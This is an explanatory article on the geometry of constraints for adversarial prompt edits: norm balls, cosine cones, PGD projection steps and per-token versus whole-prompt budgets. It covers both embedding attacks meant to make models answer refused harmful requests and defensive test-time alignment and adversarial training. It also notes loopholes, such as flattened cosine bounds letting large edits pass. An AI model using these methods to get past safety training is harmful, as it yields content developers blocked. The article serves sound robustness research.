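# Keeping modified prompts close to the original: norm balls, cosine bounds and projection steps

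## How prompts become vectors and how closeness is measured

A large language model takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and writes a reply that can depend heavily on the prompt's exact wording. Attackers modify prompts to get a model to answer dangerous requests that its developers trained it to refuse. Safety researchers modify them so that the model gives a harmless reply where it would have given a harmful one. Both usually require the modified prompt to stay close to the original, because otherwise an attack would show little about the original input, and a safety system could replace the user's question with a different one and no longer serve the user.

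The rule is usually a numerical limit, such as a maximum distance or a minimum similarity between two vectors (ordered lists of numbers). A computer can quickly check whether two vectors are close together, but checking whether the prompts behind them have the same meaning is much harder. Much of the research in this area uses closeness as a proxy for having the same meaning.

### From text to a prompt matrix

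A language model computes with numbers, so software first converts the prompt into numbers. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and each token has an ID number. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) applies GPT-4o mini's tokenizer to the sentence "tiktoken is great!" (tiktoken is OpenAI's tokenizer software). The result is six tokens, "t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!", with each space attached to the word after it. Their IDs are 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212 and 0. The tokenizer for the older GPT-4 splits "tiktoken" into "t", "ik" and "token", so the boundaries depend on the software more than on English.

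The ID numbers are only labels. Token 382 has no special relation to token 383. The model therefore looks up each ID in a large table that holds one vector per token, and it is these vectors, the token embeddings, that carry information. Training sets their values. For real sizes one can take gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), their tokenizer extends the GPT-4o one to a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, and the vectors inside both models have 2,880 numbers. The table thus holds about 579 million numbers, and the six-token sentence becomes six rows of 2,880, or 17,280 numbers in all. (In normal use a chat template puts further tokens around the user's words, so the real input has more rows.)

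This stack of rows is the prompt matrix, X, with T rows for the tokens and d columns for the size of each embedding. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) point out in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* that the model conditions its reply on this matrix and makes no further use of the tokens themselves. The documentation of vLLM, a program for running language models on a server, notes in *Prompt Embedding Inputs* that a model can process vectors outside its vocabulary table, so any matrix of the right shape will work. The vocabulary of gpt-oss corresponds to 201,088 points in a space of 2,880 dimensions, but a person who can write directly into the matrix can also use all the space between them. *MixAT* (2025), a paper on training models to withstand attacks, remarks that a vector moved slightly away from its starting point generally matches no token.

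### From text to a single vector

The prompt matrix is awkward for comparing two texts, since a sentence and its paraphrase may have different numbers of rows. For that job researchers use a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns a whole text into one vector of fixed size. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, describe a current one from Google. Suppose "tiktoken is great!" goes in:

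1. The encoder's own tokenizer, which need not cut the sentence where OpenAI's does, splits it into tokens, and a table supplies a vector of 512 numbers for each.
2. Twenty-four layers of computation update these vectors. In each layer every token's vector can draw on those of the tokens before and after it, so the vector for " great" comes to depend on what the sentence calls great.
3. The encoder averages the token vectors into one vector of 512 numbers (mean pooling).
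4. A final step maps this average to 768 numbers and divides the result by its own length, so that every text ends up with a vector of length 1.

A full page of text would also become 768 numbers. Training determines which texts get nearby vectors. Google trained EmbeddingGemma 2 on pairs of texts from web search, question answering, code retrieval and sentence similarity, and part of the training pushes the vectors of a pair together and those of unrelated texts apart. A question and its answer can therefore have nearby vectors without meaning the same thing. Baidya (2026) notes in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* that the similarity an encoder learns depends entirely on its training task, so an encoder that places paraphrases close together may still fail to place a question near its correct long-form answer.

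### Length, distance and angle

Two dimensions are enough to see how the measures work. Take the vectors a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3).

The L2 length of a vector is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a this is √(9 + 16) = 5, and b has the same length. The L-infinity length is the largest absolute value among the entries, which is 4 for both vectors. The distance between two vectors is the length of their difference. Here b − a = (1, −1), so the L2 distance is √2, about 1.41, and the L-infinity distance is 1. An L-infinity limit caps the change in each entry separately, so every entry can change by the full amount at once. Under an L2 limit, a large change in one entry leaves less room for changes in the others.

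Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors. One multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by both lengths:

cos(a, b) = (3·4 + 4·3) / (5·5) = 24/25 = 0.96

That corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, and −1 opposite directions. Cosine does not depend on vector length. The vector c = (6, 8) points the same way as a, so their cosine is 1, although the L2 distance between them is 5. A rule that allows an L2 distance of at most 2 from a would accept b and reject c, while a rule that requires a cosine of at least 0.97 would do the opposite.

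L2 distance and cosine agree for vectors of length 1, because the squared distance then equals 2 − 2cos. Scaled to length 1, a and b are √(2 − 1.92) ≈ 0.28 apart, as is any other pair with a cosine of 0.96. Limiting distance is therefore equivalent to limiting cosine for the output of an encoder like EmbeddingGemma 2, but the choice can matter a lot for token embeddings, whose lengths can vary.

### The shared problem

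The research on limited changes to an input grew up around image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input very close to a natural one that a model nevertheless gets wrong. To make this precise, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, first fix a set S of allowed perturbations and then let the attacker solve

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

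where x is the original input, δ the perturbation, y the correct label, θ the model's weights, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The search relies on the gradient, which lists for every entry of the input how fast the loss rises as that entry rises. The attacker takes a step in the direction that the gradient indicates and, if the step leads outside S, moves back to the nearest allowed point (a projection).

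For S they chose a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed L-infinity distance of the original. The ball was meant to capture perceptual similarity, on the idea that two images look alike if no pixel changes by more than a little. They left fuller notions of perceptual similarity to future research. So even for images, where the norm ball works best, it was a proxy for human judgment.

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, kept the set of allowed perturbations but minimised the model's loss instead of maximising it, so that the change helps the model recognise the object. In their experiments the change was a visible sticker, and one covering 5% of the image raised a classifier's accuracy on artificially degraded photographs by 31.7 percentage points on average.

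With prompts the problem has the same shape:

optimise J(x′) over the edited inputs x′, subject to distance(x′, x) ≤ budget

or, where the rule uses a similarity, subject to similarity(x′, x) ≥ κ. An attacker's objective J might be the probability that the model complies with a harmful request, and the attacker pushes it up. Saglam and Kalogerias, on the defending side, push down a harm score that OpenAI's moderation service assigns to the model's reply, and keep the edited matrix above a minimum cosine with the original. Only the objective separates the two. For this reason a test of the constraint on one side has some bearing on the other, although a loose limit does different damage in each case. The attacker reports a success that is really a different question, while the defender's user gets a reply to something they did not ask. (The evidence transfers imperfectly, since different objectives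 pull the input towards different parts of the allowed region.)

### Where the limit applies

The formula doesn't specify what the distance is measured between. One option is to limit changes to the token embeddings. The editor adds δ to the prompt matrix and keeps the length of δ below a radius ε, or the cosine above κ. The visible words need not change. This requires access to the model's input layer, which people have if they run a downloaded model or operate the server, but ordinary users of a chat service don't. A vLLM server accepts ready-made embeddings only if its operator enables the feature, and the documentation advises enabling it only for trusted users because a matrix of the wrong shape may crash the program.

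Another option is to set a limit on the output of a sentence encoder. The editor changes the text, passes both versions through the encoder, and discards the edit if their cosine is too low. This requires a copy of the encoder but no access to the inside of the target model. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) lists the settings of several attacks that swap words to fool BERT, an older Google language model. The attack TextFooler requires a sentence cosine of at least 0.878, and BERT-Attack only 0.2. TextFooler's official figure of 0.841 is the same limit on a scale based on the angle itself, so thresholds should be compared only on the same scale. An encoder of this kind takes text as input, so it cannot detect an edit that exists only in the embeddings. If the edited vectors still decode to the original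 words, the two texts are identical and their cosine is 1.

Finally, the limit can apply directly to the text, so it also works for people who can only type prompts. BERT-Attack may replace at most 40% of the words. TextFooler restricts which words can be swapped: the old and new word must have a cosine of at least 0.5 in a set of word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and move antonyms apart. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, also list a cap on the number of changed characters, a grammar check, and a requirement that readers not suspect tampering. Their examples show that the number of changes only loosely tracks the change in meaning. Changing Shakespeare's "summer's day" to "winter's day" replaces one word but alters the meaning of the line, while a heavily misspelled version containing "5umm3r's" changes many characters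 but is still legible.

These limits combine freely, and BERT-Attack uses both an encoder threshold and a word cap.

### What "the same meaning" can mean

All of these limits are supposed to preserve the prompt's meaning, which can be understood in at least three ways. Two prompts can count as having the same meaning if people who read both agree that they do, if they have the same correct answer, or if the model treats them as the same request, either by giving the same answer or by making the same choice between answering and refusing.

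All of these often hold together, but not always. Morris and colleagues imagine a task in which a model classifies passages as Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" would keep the meaning the same for a reader but change the correct answer from Modern to Early Modern.

Prompts that mean the same thing to people often get different answers from a model. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had a language model paraphrase factual and mathematical questions. They removed paraphrases that shared too many words with the original and ran automatic checks that the rest asked for exactly the same information. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that both versions asked the same thing in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. Thirteen models then answered the questions, with random sampling switched off so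 that chance could not explain a difference. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than about five points, but up to 23% of questions changed between right and wrong, and up to 47% of the paraphrase sets got conflicting answers from the same model. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-4.1, are well behind today's best, so the exact rates may be out of date.

Stronger models seem to change their answers less often when a prompt is reworded. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) looked at 43 theorems that every model in their comparison judged correctly in the original wording. Equivalent rewordings flipped the answer on 41.9% of them for Claude Haiku 4.5 (18 theorems) and on 4.7% for DeepSeek V3 (two theorems). They also audited 15 machine-written paraphrases of one type and found that 47% were not equivalent to the original, so a flipped answer counts against the model only if somebody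 has checked the rewording.

A small change to an input can also alter the correct answer without changing the model's output. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies this with image changes that stay inside the norm ball but alter the label a person would give. On such images, a classifier agreed with human labellers in 60% of cases when a program had made the changes and in 12% when people had made them by hand.

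Prompts can look the same to a reader and still get different responses from the model, and edits to the embeddings give the most extreme case. In Saglam and Kalogerias's experiments, the edited vectors decoded to the original words every time, yet the model's reply changed from harmful to safe. This kind of defence aims only to change how the model handles the prompt, and it needs no extra step to keep the text the same for a reader.

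## Norm balls and the projection step

The simplest limit on an edit to the token embeddings is a norm ball of radius ε. A common way to search the ball is projected gradient descent (PGD), which alternates gradient steps with projections and which Mądry and colleagues used on images. The method is still called PGD when an attacker uses gradient ascent to raise a loss.

### One run, step by step

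1. Start with δ = 0, or with a random δ inside the ball.
2. Run the model on X0 + δ and compute the gradient g of the objective.
3. Take a step of fixed length α along the gradient: δ ← δ + α·g/‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. To lower the objective, subtract the step instead.
4. If δ now lies outside the ball, project it back to the nearest point inside.
5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

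Saglam and Kalogerias give a practical reason for fixing the step length. With raw gradients, some steps would be too short to make progress and others long enough to throw the embeddings into regions that the model never met in training. (Their cosine bound needs a different projection.)

For example, suppose a single token has two numbers, the radius is 0.1 and each step has length 0.06. If the first gradient is (6, 8), which has length 10, the step is 0.06 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.036, 0.048), and δ is still inside the ball. If the gradient at the new point is (0, 5), the next step adds (0, 0.06), which makes δ = (0.036, 0.108). That vector has length 0.114, so the projection shrinks it to (0.032, 0.095), on the edge of the ball. Another step in the same direction and another projection give (0.020, 0.098). If the gradient keeps this direction, further steps move δ along the edge towards (0,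 0.1), the point of the ball furthest in that direction.

Mądry and colleagues instead keep only the sign of each gradient entry and move every entry of the input up or down by the same amount α. This suits an L-infinity ball, but the step's L2 length is α·√d for an input of d numbers, or about 54α for an embedding of 2,880 numbers (the size in gpt-oss). Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, combine signed steps with an L2 ball, so one can't compare step sizes between papers without checking which kind of step each paper uses.

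Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, describes a complete procedure for training GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model, to withstand such perturbations. Each token's perturbation starts at a random point in its own L2 ball. It then takes ten steps, each a quarter of the radius long, with a projection after each step. The steps total 2.5 times the radius, which is enough to cross the ball.

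A single step of length ε from the centre lands on the edge and needs no projection, so it takes much less compute, but it may miss the worst points. Elimadi trained a model against one-step perturbations, and its loss was 1.20 under that attack but 24.70 under the ten-step version. Xhonneux and colleagues got better results with one-step training, which cut the success rate of the GCG attack against Gemma, a small Google model, by 62.5 percentage points. But GCG appends real tokens to the prompt, so the two studies didn't test the same thing.

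PGD probably gives a good estimate of the highest loss inside a ball. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The final losses fell in a narrow range without extreme outliers, although the final points were far apart, with angles near 90 degrees between them. In *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), a paper on training language models with perturbed embeddings, PGD also converged to almost the same loss from 100 random starts. Neither experiment rules out a rare point with a higher loss.

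A random change affects the model far less than a gradient-based change of the same length. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, explain that in a high-dimensional space a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. In 2,880 dimensions, only about 1/54 of its length typically lies along the gradient. They trained text classifiers with both kinds of perturbation, and every version trained with gradient-based ones beat every version trained with random ones. One therefore can't predict much about a change's effect on the model from its length without also knowing how its direction was chosen.

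### The two projections

For an L2 ball, the projection multiplies the whole perturbation by one number:

δ ← δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖)

If δ is already short enough, the factor is 1 and δ stays the same. For an L-infinity ball, the projection clips each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε.

If δ = (0.3, 0.4) and ε = 0.1, the L2 length of δ is 0.5, so the L2 projection multiplies δ by 0.2 and gives (0.06, 0.08). Clipping each coordinate to 0.1 gives (0.1, 0.1), whose L2 length is 0.141. Clipping changes the direction of δ from about 53 degrees to 45, while the L2 projection preserves it.

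The gap between 0.1 and 0.141 grows with the number of dimensions. A vector with all d entries at the limit ε has L2 length ε·√d. For an embedding of 2,880 numbers and ε = 0.1, that is about 5.4, or 54 times what an L2 ball of the same radius allows. To guarantee an L2 length of at most 0.1, the L-infinity radius would have to be about 0.0019. Readers therefore can't interpret a radius unless the paper specifies the norm.

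In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply an L-infinity limit to changes in a question's embeddings. Their objective rewards changes to the model's written reasoning and penalises changes to its answer, to find perturbations that spoil the explanation but leave the answer correct. They call these perturbations imperceptible. For images, that means a viewer can't see the change, but nobody sees embeddings, so here it mainly means that the token sequence stays the same.

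Both projections take almost no computation. Projecting onto the embeddings of real tokens takes much more, because it requires a search through the vocabulary. *K-PGD*, a 2026 conference submission, treats that search as the main bottleneck.

Neither formula includes a measure of meaning. Zhu and colleagues keep the length of δ small "to preserve the semantics", and assume that the perturbation should not change the model's prediction. That assumption may be good enough for training, since they want a more accurate model and do not need the perturbed prompt to be readable.

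### One budget per token or one for the whole prompt

A prompt has many embeddings, so the rule must also specify whether the radius applies to each embedding or to the whole prompt. A per-token budget gives every row of δ its own ball. A whole-prompt budget limits the Frobenius norm of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and each may move by 0.05. If all of them use their full allowance, the matrix moves by √(100 · 0.05²) = 0.5. A whole-prompt budget of 0.5 permits the same edit, but it also permits an edit that spends everything on one token, which then moves ten times as far as the per-token rule would let it. For a short prompt of three tokens, the two projections treat the same perturbation like this (the whole-prompt budget is 0.05·√3 ≈ 0.087, so that the totals match):

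| Token | Length of its change before projection | After per-token projection | After whole-prompt projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

The whole-prompt projection shrinks all three changes by the same factor, so the token that moved most still takes up most of the allowed change. This seems the riskier choice for text, since one word such as "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

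Prompt length also affects how much change each rule allows. If each token can change by up to 0.05, the maximum total change grows with the square root of the number of tokens, from 0.5 for 100 tokens to about 0.71 for 200. If the total is capped at 0.5 and split evenly, each token can change by 0.05 in a 100-token prompt but only 0.01 in a 2,500-token prompt.

Early work on text used whole-prompt budgets. Miyato and colleagues joined all the word embeddings of a text into one long vector and limited its L2 change. Zhu and colleagues put one Frobenius limit on the change to the embedding matrix and tuned it separately for each language task, with values from 0.01 to 0.6. Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, objected that such a limit ignores how much more some tokens matter to the task than others. Their method scales each token's perturbation by its length divided by the length of the largest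 perturbation in the text. If a text has two tokens with perturbations of length 0.2 and 0.1, the scaling factors are 1 and 0.5. The method then applies a Frobenius projection to the whole matrix.

BERT trained with this method scored 80.9 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, compared with 78.3 with ordinary training and 79.4 with Zhu and colleagues' method. Li and Qiu also changed where the perturbations start, so the new limit may not explain the whole improvement. Their rule allows the largest perturbations for the tokens with the largest gradients. This suits training on difficult examples, but someone who wants to preserve meaning might well want the opposite.

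Elimadi and Xhonneux and colleagues both use plain per-token L2 balls with the same radius for every token.

### Relative radii and the problem of growing embeddings

An absolute radius is hard to interpret without knowing how long the embeddings are. A change of 0.05 is 5% of an embedding of length 1 and 0.5% of an embedding of length 10, and models differ in the lengths they use. Elimadi therefore states the radius as a fraction of the mean token-embedding length:

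ε = relative radius × mean length of the token embeddings

The relative radii in that paper are 0.05, 0.075 and 0.10. If the mean length is 2, a relative radius of 0.05 becomes ε = 0.1. Since the radius depends on the mean, the allowance still varies from token to token: a token whose own embedding has length 0.5 can move by 20% of it, and one with length 4 by only 2.5%. (A relative radius also limits how far an embedding can turn, which links it to cosine bounds.)

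Xhonneux and colleagues scale their radii in the same way. They use 0.05 for Mistral and Llama 2 and 0.075 for Zephyr. For Gemma and Phi-3-mini, they give 0.1 in the main text but list 0.3 in the appendix for one of their two training methods. These settings are worth checking against the code before reuse. The right radius depends on how much usefulness the trainers will give up for robustness.

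Miyato and colleagues trained a classifier to withstand perturbations of a fixed length, but training could also change the classifier's embeddings. It could therefore have met the objective without making the classifier more robust, by making every embedding 100 times longer and scaling the values back down in a later layer. The classifier would behave the same on clean text, but a perturbation of length 5 would have only the effect that one of length 0.05 had before.

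To close this loophole they normalised the embeddings. From each one they subtracted the average embedding, and they divided each entry by its standard deviation, with both figures weighted by how often each word occurs in the training texts:

v̄ = (v − E(v)) / √Var(v)

After normalisation, every embedding entry varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, whatever the model does to the raw values. This also makes the radius interpretable. For film reviews, with embeddings of 256 numbers, a radius of 5 worked well. A normalised embedding of that size has a typical length of √256 = 16. The average review had 239 words, and their embeddings joined into one vector have a length of about 247, so the radius is about 2% of that length. If the change is spread evenly, each word's embedding can move by 0.32, also about 2% of its length. If the change is all in one word, that word's embedding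 can move by 31% of its length.

Zhu and colleagues, who started from extensively pretrained models, dropped the normalisation. A relative radius offers another protection. Elimadi recomputes the mean embedding length for each small batch of training text, so the radius would grow if the model made its embeddings longer.

### Trust regions in the strict and the loose sense

Papers on prompt editing sometimes call the permitted area around the original prompt a trust region. In optimisation theory the term has a narrower meaning. The optimiser builds a simple approximation of the objective around its current point, often a quadratic one, and treats it as accurate only within a certain radius. It takes the step with the best predicted result within that radius, then compares the actual improvement with the predicted one. The radius grows for the next step if the two agree well and shrinks if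 they don't.

Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks*, used the method in this strict sense to fool image classifiers. They approximate the gap between the classifier's score for the correct label and its score for a wrong one, and look for the step that closes the gap fastest. With their typical settings, the radius grows by a fixed factor when the actual change is more than 0.9 times the predicted one, and shrinks by the same factor when it is below 0.5 times. If the approximation predicts that the gap will fall by 2.0, an actual fall of 1.9 gives a ratio of 0.95, so the next step may be longer, while a fall of 0.8 gives a ratio of 0.4, so the next step must be shorter. The attack stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake.

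Such a region moves with the search, so after k steps of radius r, the input can be as far as k·r from the original. Ten steps of 0.1 in the same direction move it 1.0 away, and even ten steps at right angles to one another move it 0.32. A fixed ball of radius 0.1 around the original keeps the input within 0.1 of it after any number of steps. This difference matters for preserving meaning, because with a moving region, each version of a prompt can be close to the previous one while the last is far from the first.

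Yao and colleagues measured the total distance afterwards instead of fixing it in advance. They divided the length of the change by the length of the image. For a ResNet that classifies small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, this ratio averaged 0.66% in L2 length and reached 3.96% in the worst case. These changes are small, but the worst is six times the average, and nothing in the method would have ruled out a larger one. A version with a small fixed step radius gave almost the same figures, so the changes were not small because of the adaptive radius.

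Zhu and colleagues point out that after t steps of length α, PGD in a ball of radius ε keeps the perturbed prompt within αt of its starting point and within ε of the original. Either limit can be the tighter one. For SST-2, a film-review sentiment task, they used two steps of 0.1 in a ball of radius 0.6. Two such steps from the centre could never reach the edge, so the projection would have no effect. Zhu and colleagues start from a random point instead, and note that the perturbation can then reach the full radius. A stated radius is therefore an upper limit, and the actual changes may be much smaller if the steps are few and short.

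The term has yet another use in reinforcement learning. *TROLL* (2025), a method for training language models, limits how far the model's probabilities for each output token may move from those of its previous version. If they move too far, it projects them back, leaving the prompt unchanged.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the term "trust region" loosely in *EmbedGrad*. They tune the embeddings of an instruction such as "please reason step by step" so that a model solves more problems, and report that the optimisation stays "within a trust region around the original embedding". As evidence, they compared the tuned vectors with the whole vocabulary and found that each still matched its original token best. But their objective only minimises the error on the training examples. The method has no radius, no projection step and no comparison of predicted with actual improvement. The edits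 may have stayed small because training was short (five to ten passes over the data) and the learning rate was low, so a longer run could have moved the embeddings further from the original.

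## Cosine bounds and how to project onto them

A norm ball limits how far an edit moves the embeddings, while a cosine bound limits how far it turns them: the edited prompt matrix Z must satisfy cos(Z, X0) ≥ κ, where X0 is the original matrix. To take the cosine of two matrices, one usually joins the rows of each into one long vector. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026), which aims to stop models from producing toxic text, uses cosine because it measures alignment of direction independently of magnitude. The allowed set therefore has a very different shape from a ball.

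### The shape of the allowed set

Let u be the vector of length 1 that points along X0. Any edited prompt Z splits into a part along u and a remainder w perpendicular to it:

Z = a·u + w

Let r be the length of w. The length of Z is then √(a² + r²), its cosine with X0 is a/√(a² + r²), and the rule becomes

a ≥ κ·√(a² + r²)

If κ is above 0 and θ = arccos κ is the largest allowed angle, the cosine bound is the same as r ≤ a·tan θ. The perpendicular part, r, can be large if the part along the original, a, is large too.

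If Z satisfies the rule, so do 2Z and Z/100, because both sides of the inequality scale by the same factor. The allowed set therefore consists of rays from the origin, which together form a cone with X0 as its axis and θ as the angle between the axis and the side.

The cone is convex when κ is at least 0, meaning that the straight line between two allowed points stays inside it. Suppose Z1 and Z2 are allowed points, with parts a1 and a2 along u. Adding their inequalities gives a1 + a2 ≥ κ(‖Z1‖ + ‖Z2‖). The sum of two vectors' lengths is at least the length of their sum, so the right-hand side is at least κ‖Z1 + Z2‖, and Z1 + Z2 is also allowed. The midpoint is half that sum, so it lies on the same ray and is allowed too. The argument fails for negative κ. If κ = −0.5, two vectors of equal length at 120 degrees on either side of X0 are both allowed, but their midpoint points in the opposite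 direction to X0, with a cosine of −1.

A closed convex set has exactly one nearest point to any point outside it, so "project back onto the set" is a complete instruction when κ is at least 0. Saglam and Kalogerias tested values from 0 to 0.95, all in the convex range. (The cosine of the zero vector is undefined, but the inequality above holds for it, so the usual convention counts it as part of the cone.)

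### Finding the nearest allowed point

Suppose Z is outside the cone. Its nearest allowed point must lie in the plane that contains u and w, since any movement out of that plane only adds distance. In this plane Z has the coordinates (a, r), and the side of the cone is a ray from the origin in the direction (cos θ, sin θ). The nearest point on the line through that ray is at distance t from the origin, where t is the dot product of the two:

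t = a·cos θ + r·sin θ

If t is positive, the projection of Z is

t·(cos θ·u + sin θ·w/r)

If t is zero or negative, which happens when a ≤ −r·tan θ, the nearest point of the cone is its tip, the zero vector.

For example, let u = (1, 0), Z = (3, 4) and κ = 0.8, so cos θ = 0.8 and sin θ = 0.6. The cosine between Z and u is 3/5 = 0.6, which is below κ. Then t = 3·0.8 + 4·0.6 = 4.8, and the projection is 4.8·(0.8, 0.6) = (3.84, 2.88). Its cosine with u is exactly 0.8, and its distance from Z is 1.4.

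Mathematicians call this set the Lorentz cone or second-order cone. Bauschke, Bui and Wang (2017), in *Projecting onto the intersection of a cone and a sphere*, describe it by the inequality ‖x‖ ≤ αξ, and their projection formula matches the one above when α = tan θ. *SOC-Net* (2026), a paper on neural networks whose outputs must stay inside such a cone, gives the standard version for a 45-degree angle, where the sine and cosine are equal and the projection simplifies to (a + r)/2 · (u + w/r).

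A projection that ends at zero would erase the prompt, because every token would get the same zero vector. *Risk reversal for least squares estimators under nested convex constraints* (2026), a statistics paper, states that the projection onto a closed convex cone is zero exactly when the point lies in the polar cone, which is the set of vectors at 90 degrees or more to everything in the original cone. Here the polar cone is centered on the direction opposite to X0, with an angle of 90° − θ between its axis and its side. At κ = 0.2 that angle is only 11.5 degrees, so the edit would have to reverse the prompt almost perfectly. At κ = 0.98 it is 78.5 degrees, which makes the region much larger but still hard to reach by small steps. The distance between two vectors at 90 degrees or more is at least the norm of either one, so a single step from inside the original cone to the polar cone would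 have to be at least as large as the norm of the current prompt matrix.

### Turning the vector without shortening it

The nearest-point projection usually shortens the vector. In the example the length fell from 5 to 4.8. In general it falls by a factor equal to the cosine of the excess angle, here about 16 degrees. An alternative is to rotate Z towards X0 until it reaches the side of the cone, and leave its length alone:

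‖Z‖·(cos θ·u + sin θ·w/r)

For Z = (3, 4) this gives (4, 3), which is 1.41 from Z instead of 1.40. Bauschke and colleagues prove that the rotated vector is the nearest allowed point among those of the same length. It is also never zero. The only difficult case is when Z points exactly opposite to X0. Then w is zero and every direction on the side of the cone is equally close, so the software has to pick one.

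The two methods differ by 1% in that example, but the difference can build up over a search. Suppose the current vector has length 1 and lies on the side of the cone, and each gradient step has length 0.5 and points straight outwards, at a right angle to the vector. The nearest-point projection undoes the step completely, so the length stays at 1. Rotation keeps the length after the step, which is √(1 + 0.25) = 1.12. After ten such steps, the length is √(1 + 10·0.25) = 1.87. The name "length-preserving" is slightly misleading, since rotating after every step can make embeddings much longer.

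Papers do not always specify which method they use. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias project the matrix "back onto the boundary of the corresponding cosine ball", and define the operation only as projection onto the set of matrices with a high enough cosine. Their detoxification paper has much the same wording. In optimisation, projection normally means the nearest point, so this is probably what they did, but rotation also ends on the boundary. (The term "cosine ball" doesn't help, since the set is a cone and has no limit on length.)

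Either method requires a vector that the editor can overwrite. The projected vector is just as easy to compute with a sentence encoder, but there may be no text that the encoder would map to it, so systems with an encoder threshold usually discard edits that fail it rather than project them.

### Converting between cosines, angles and distances

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) converts a distance budget η on an encoder's output into a minimum cosine of 1 − η²/2. The conversion applies to vectors of length 1, because the squared distance between them equals 2 − 2cos. For example, a budget of 0.2 gives a minimum cosine of 0.98.

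Token embeddings vary in length, so they need a different conversion. If a ball around X0 has a radius of ρ times the length of X0, with ρ below 1, every vector in the ball has a cosine of at least √(1 − ρ²) with X0. The vector at the largest angle to X0 lies where a line from the origin is tangent to the ball. That line meets the radius at a right angle, so the sine of the largest angle is ρ and its cosine is √(1 − ρ²).

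| Minimum cosine κ | Largest angle | Largest distance from the original, both of length 1 | Relative radius ρ of the ball that guarantees κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9987 | 2.9° | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.98 | 11.5° | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.85 | 31.8° | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 78.5° | 1.26 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 90° | 1.41 | 1.00 |

Cosine limits for sentence encoders are often between 0.85 and 0.98, while Saglam and Kalogerias set κ = 0.2 for token embeddings. The same cosine can mean very different things in the two spaces, so the table compares the geometry of the limits and not how well they preserve meaning.

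For token embeddings, a relative radius of 0.05, which both Elimadi and Xhonneux et al. use in training, guarantees a cosine of 0.9987 for a token of average length and 0.98 for one a quarter as long. Even the shorter token can turn by at most 11.5 degrees, whereas a cosine bound of κ = 0.2 lets a vector turn by up to 78.5 degrees. At that limit, the part perpendicular to the original is 4.9 times as long as the part along it and accounts for 96% of the squared length.

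A cosine of 0.2 is still far above what chance would produce. A 100-token prompt in gpt-oss is a matrix of 288,000 numbers, and a random matrix of that size typically has a cosine of about 0.002 with the original. The limit rules out unrelated random matrices but allows very large edits.

A norm ball implies a cosine bound, but not the reverse. A ball with ρ = 0.05 lies inside the cone for κ = 0.9987, but that cone also contains vectors a thousand times as long as X0. If a system uses both limits, the cosine bound matters only when κ is above √(1 − ρ²). With ρ = 0.5, for example, the ball already guarantees a cosine of about 0.87, so a bound of 0.85 would never reject anything.

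### One cosine for the whole prompt or one per token

When a prompt matrix is flattened into one long vector, unchanged tokens can keep the cosine high even if other tokens have changed a lot. The dot product of two flattened matrices is the sum of the dot products of their corresponding rows, so if all the rows have the same norm before and after the edit, the flattened cosine is the average of the per-token cosines.

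Suppose a prompt has 100 token embeddings of equal length, and an edit replaces one with a perpendicular vector of the same length. Ninety-nine tokens then have a cosine of 1 and one has a cosine of 0, so the flattened cosine is 0.99. This passes even the strictest encoder thresholds above, although the whole request could depend on the replaced word. Replacing 80 tokens this way gives a cosine of 0.2, which still satisfies κ = 0.2. The bound is even weaker if the new embeddings are similar to the old ones. If each has a cosine of 0.3 with the embedding it replaces, an edit could replace all 100 tokens and score 0.3.

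A per-token bound requires every row to have a cosine of at least κ with its own original. The projection is the same formula applied to each row separately. One perpendicular row breaks this bound at any κ above 0, however long the prompt is. The two versions also respond differently to changes in length, as these edits to the same 100-token prompt illustrate:

| Edit | Flattened cosine | Lowest per-token cosine |
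| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace one token with a perpendicular vector | 0.99 | 0 |
| Reverse the direction of one embedding | 0.98 | −1 |
| Replace 80 tokens with perpendicular vectors | 0.20 | 0 |
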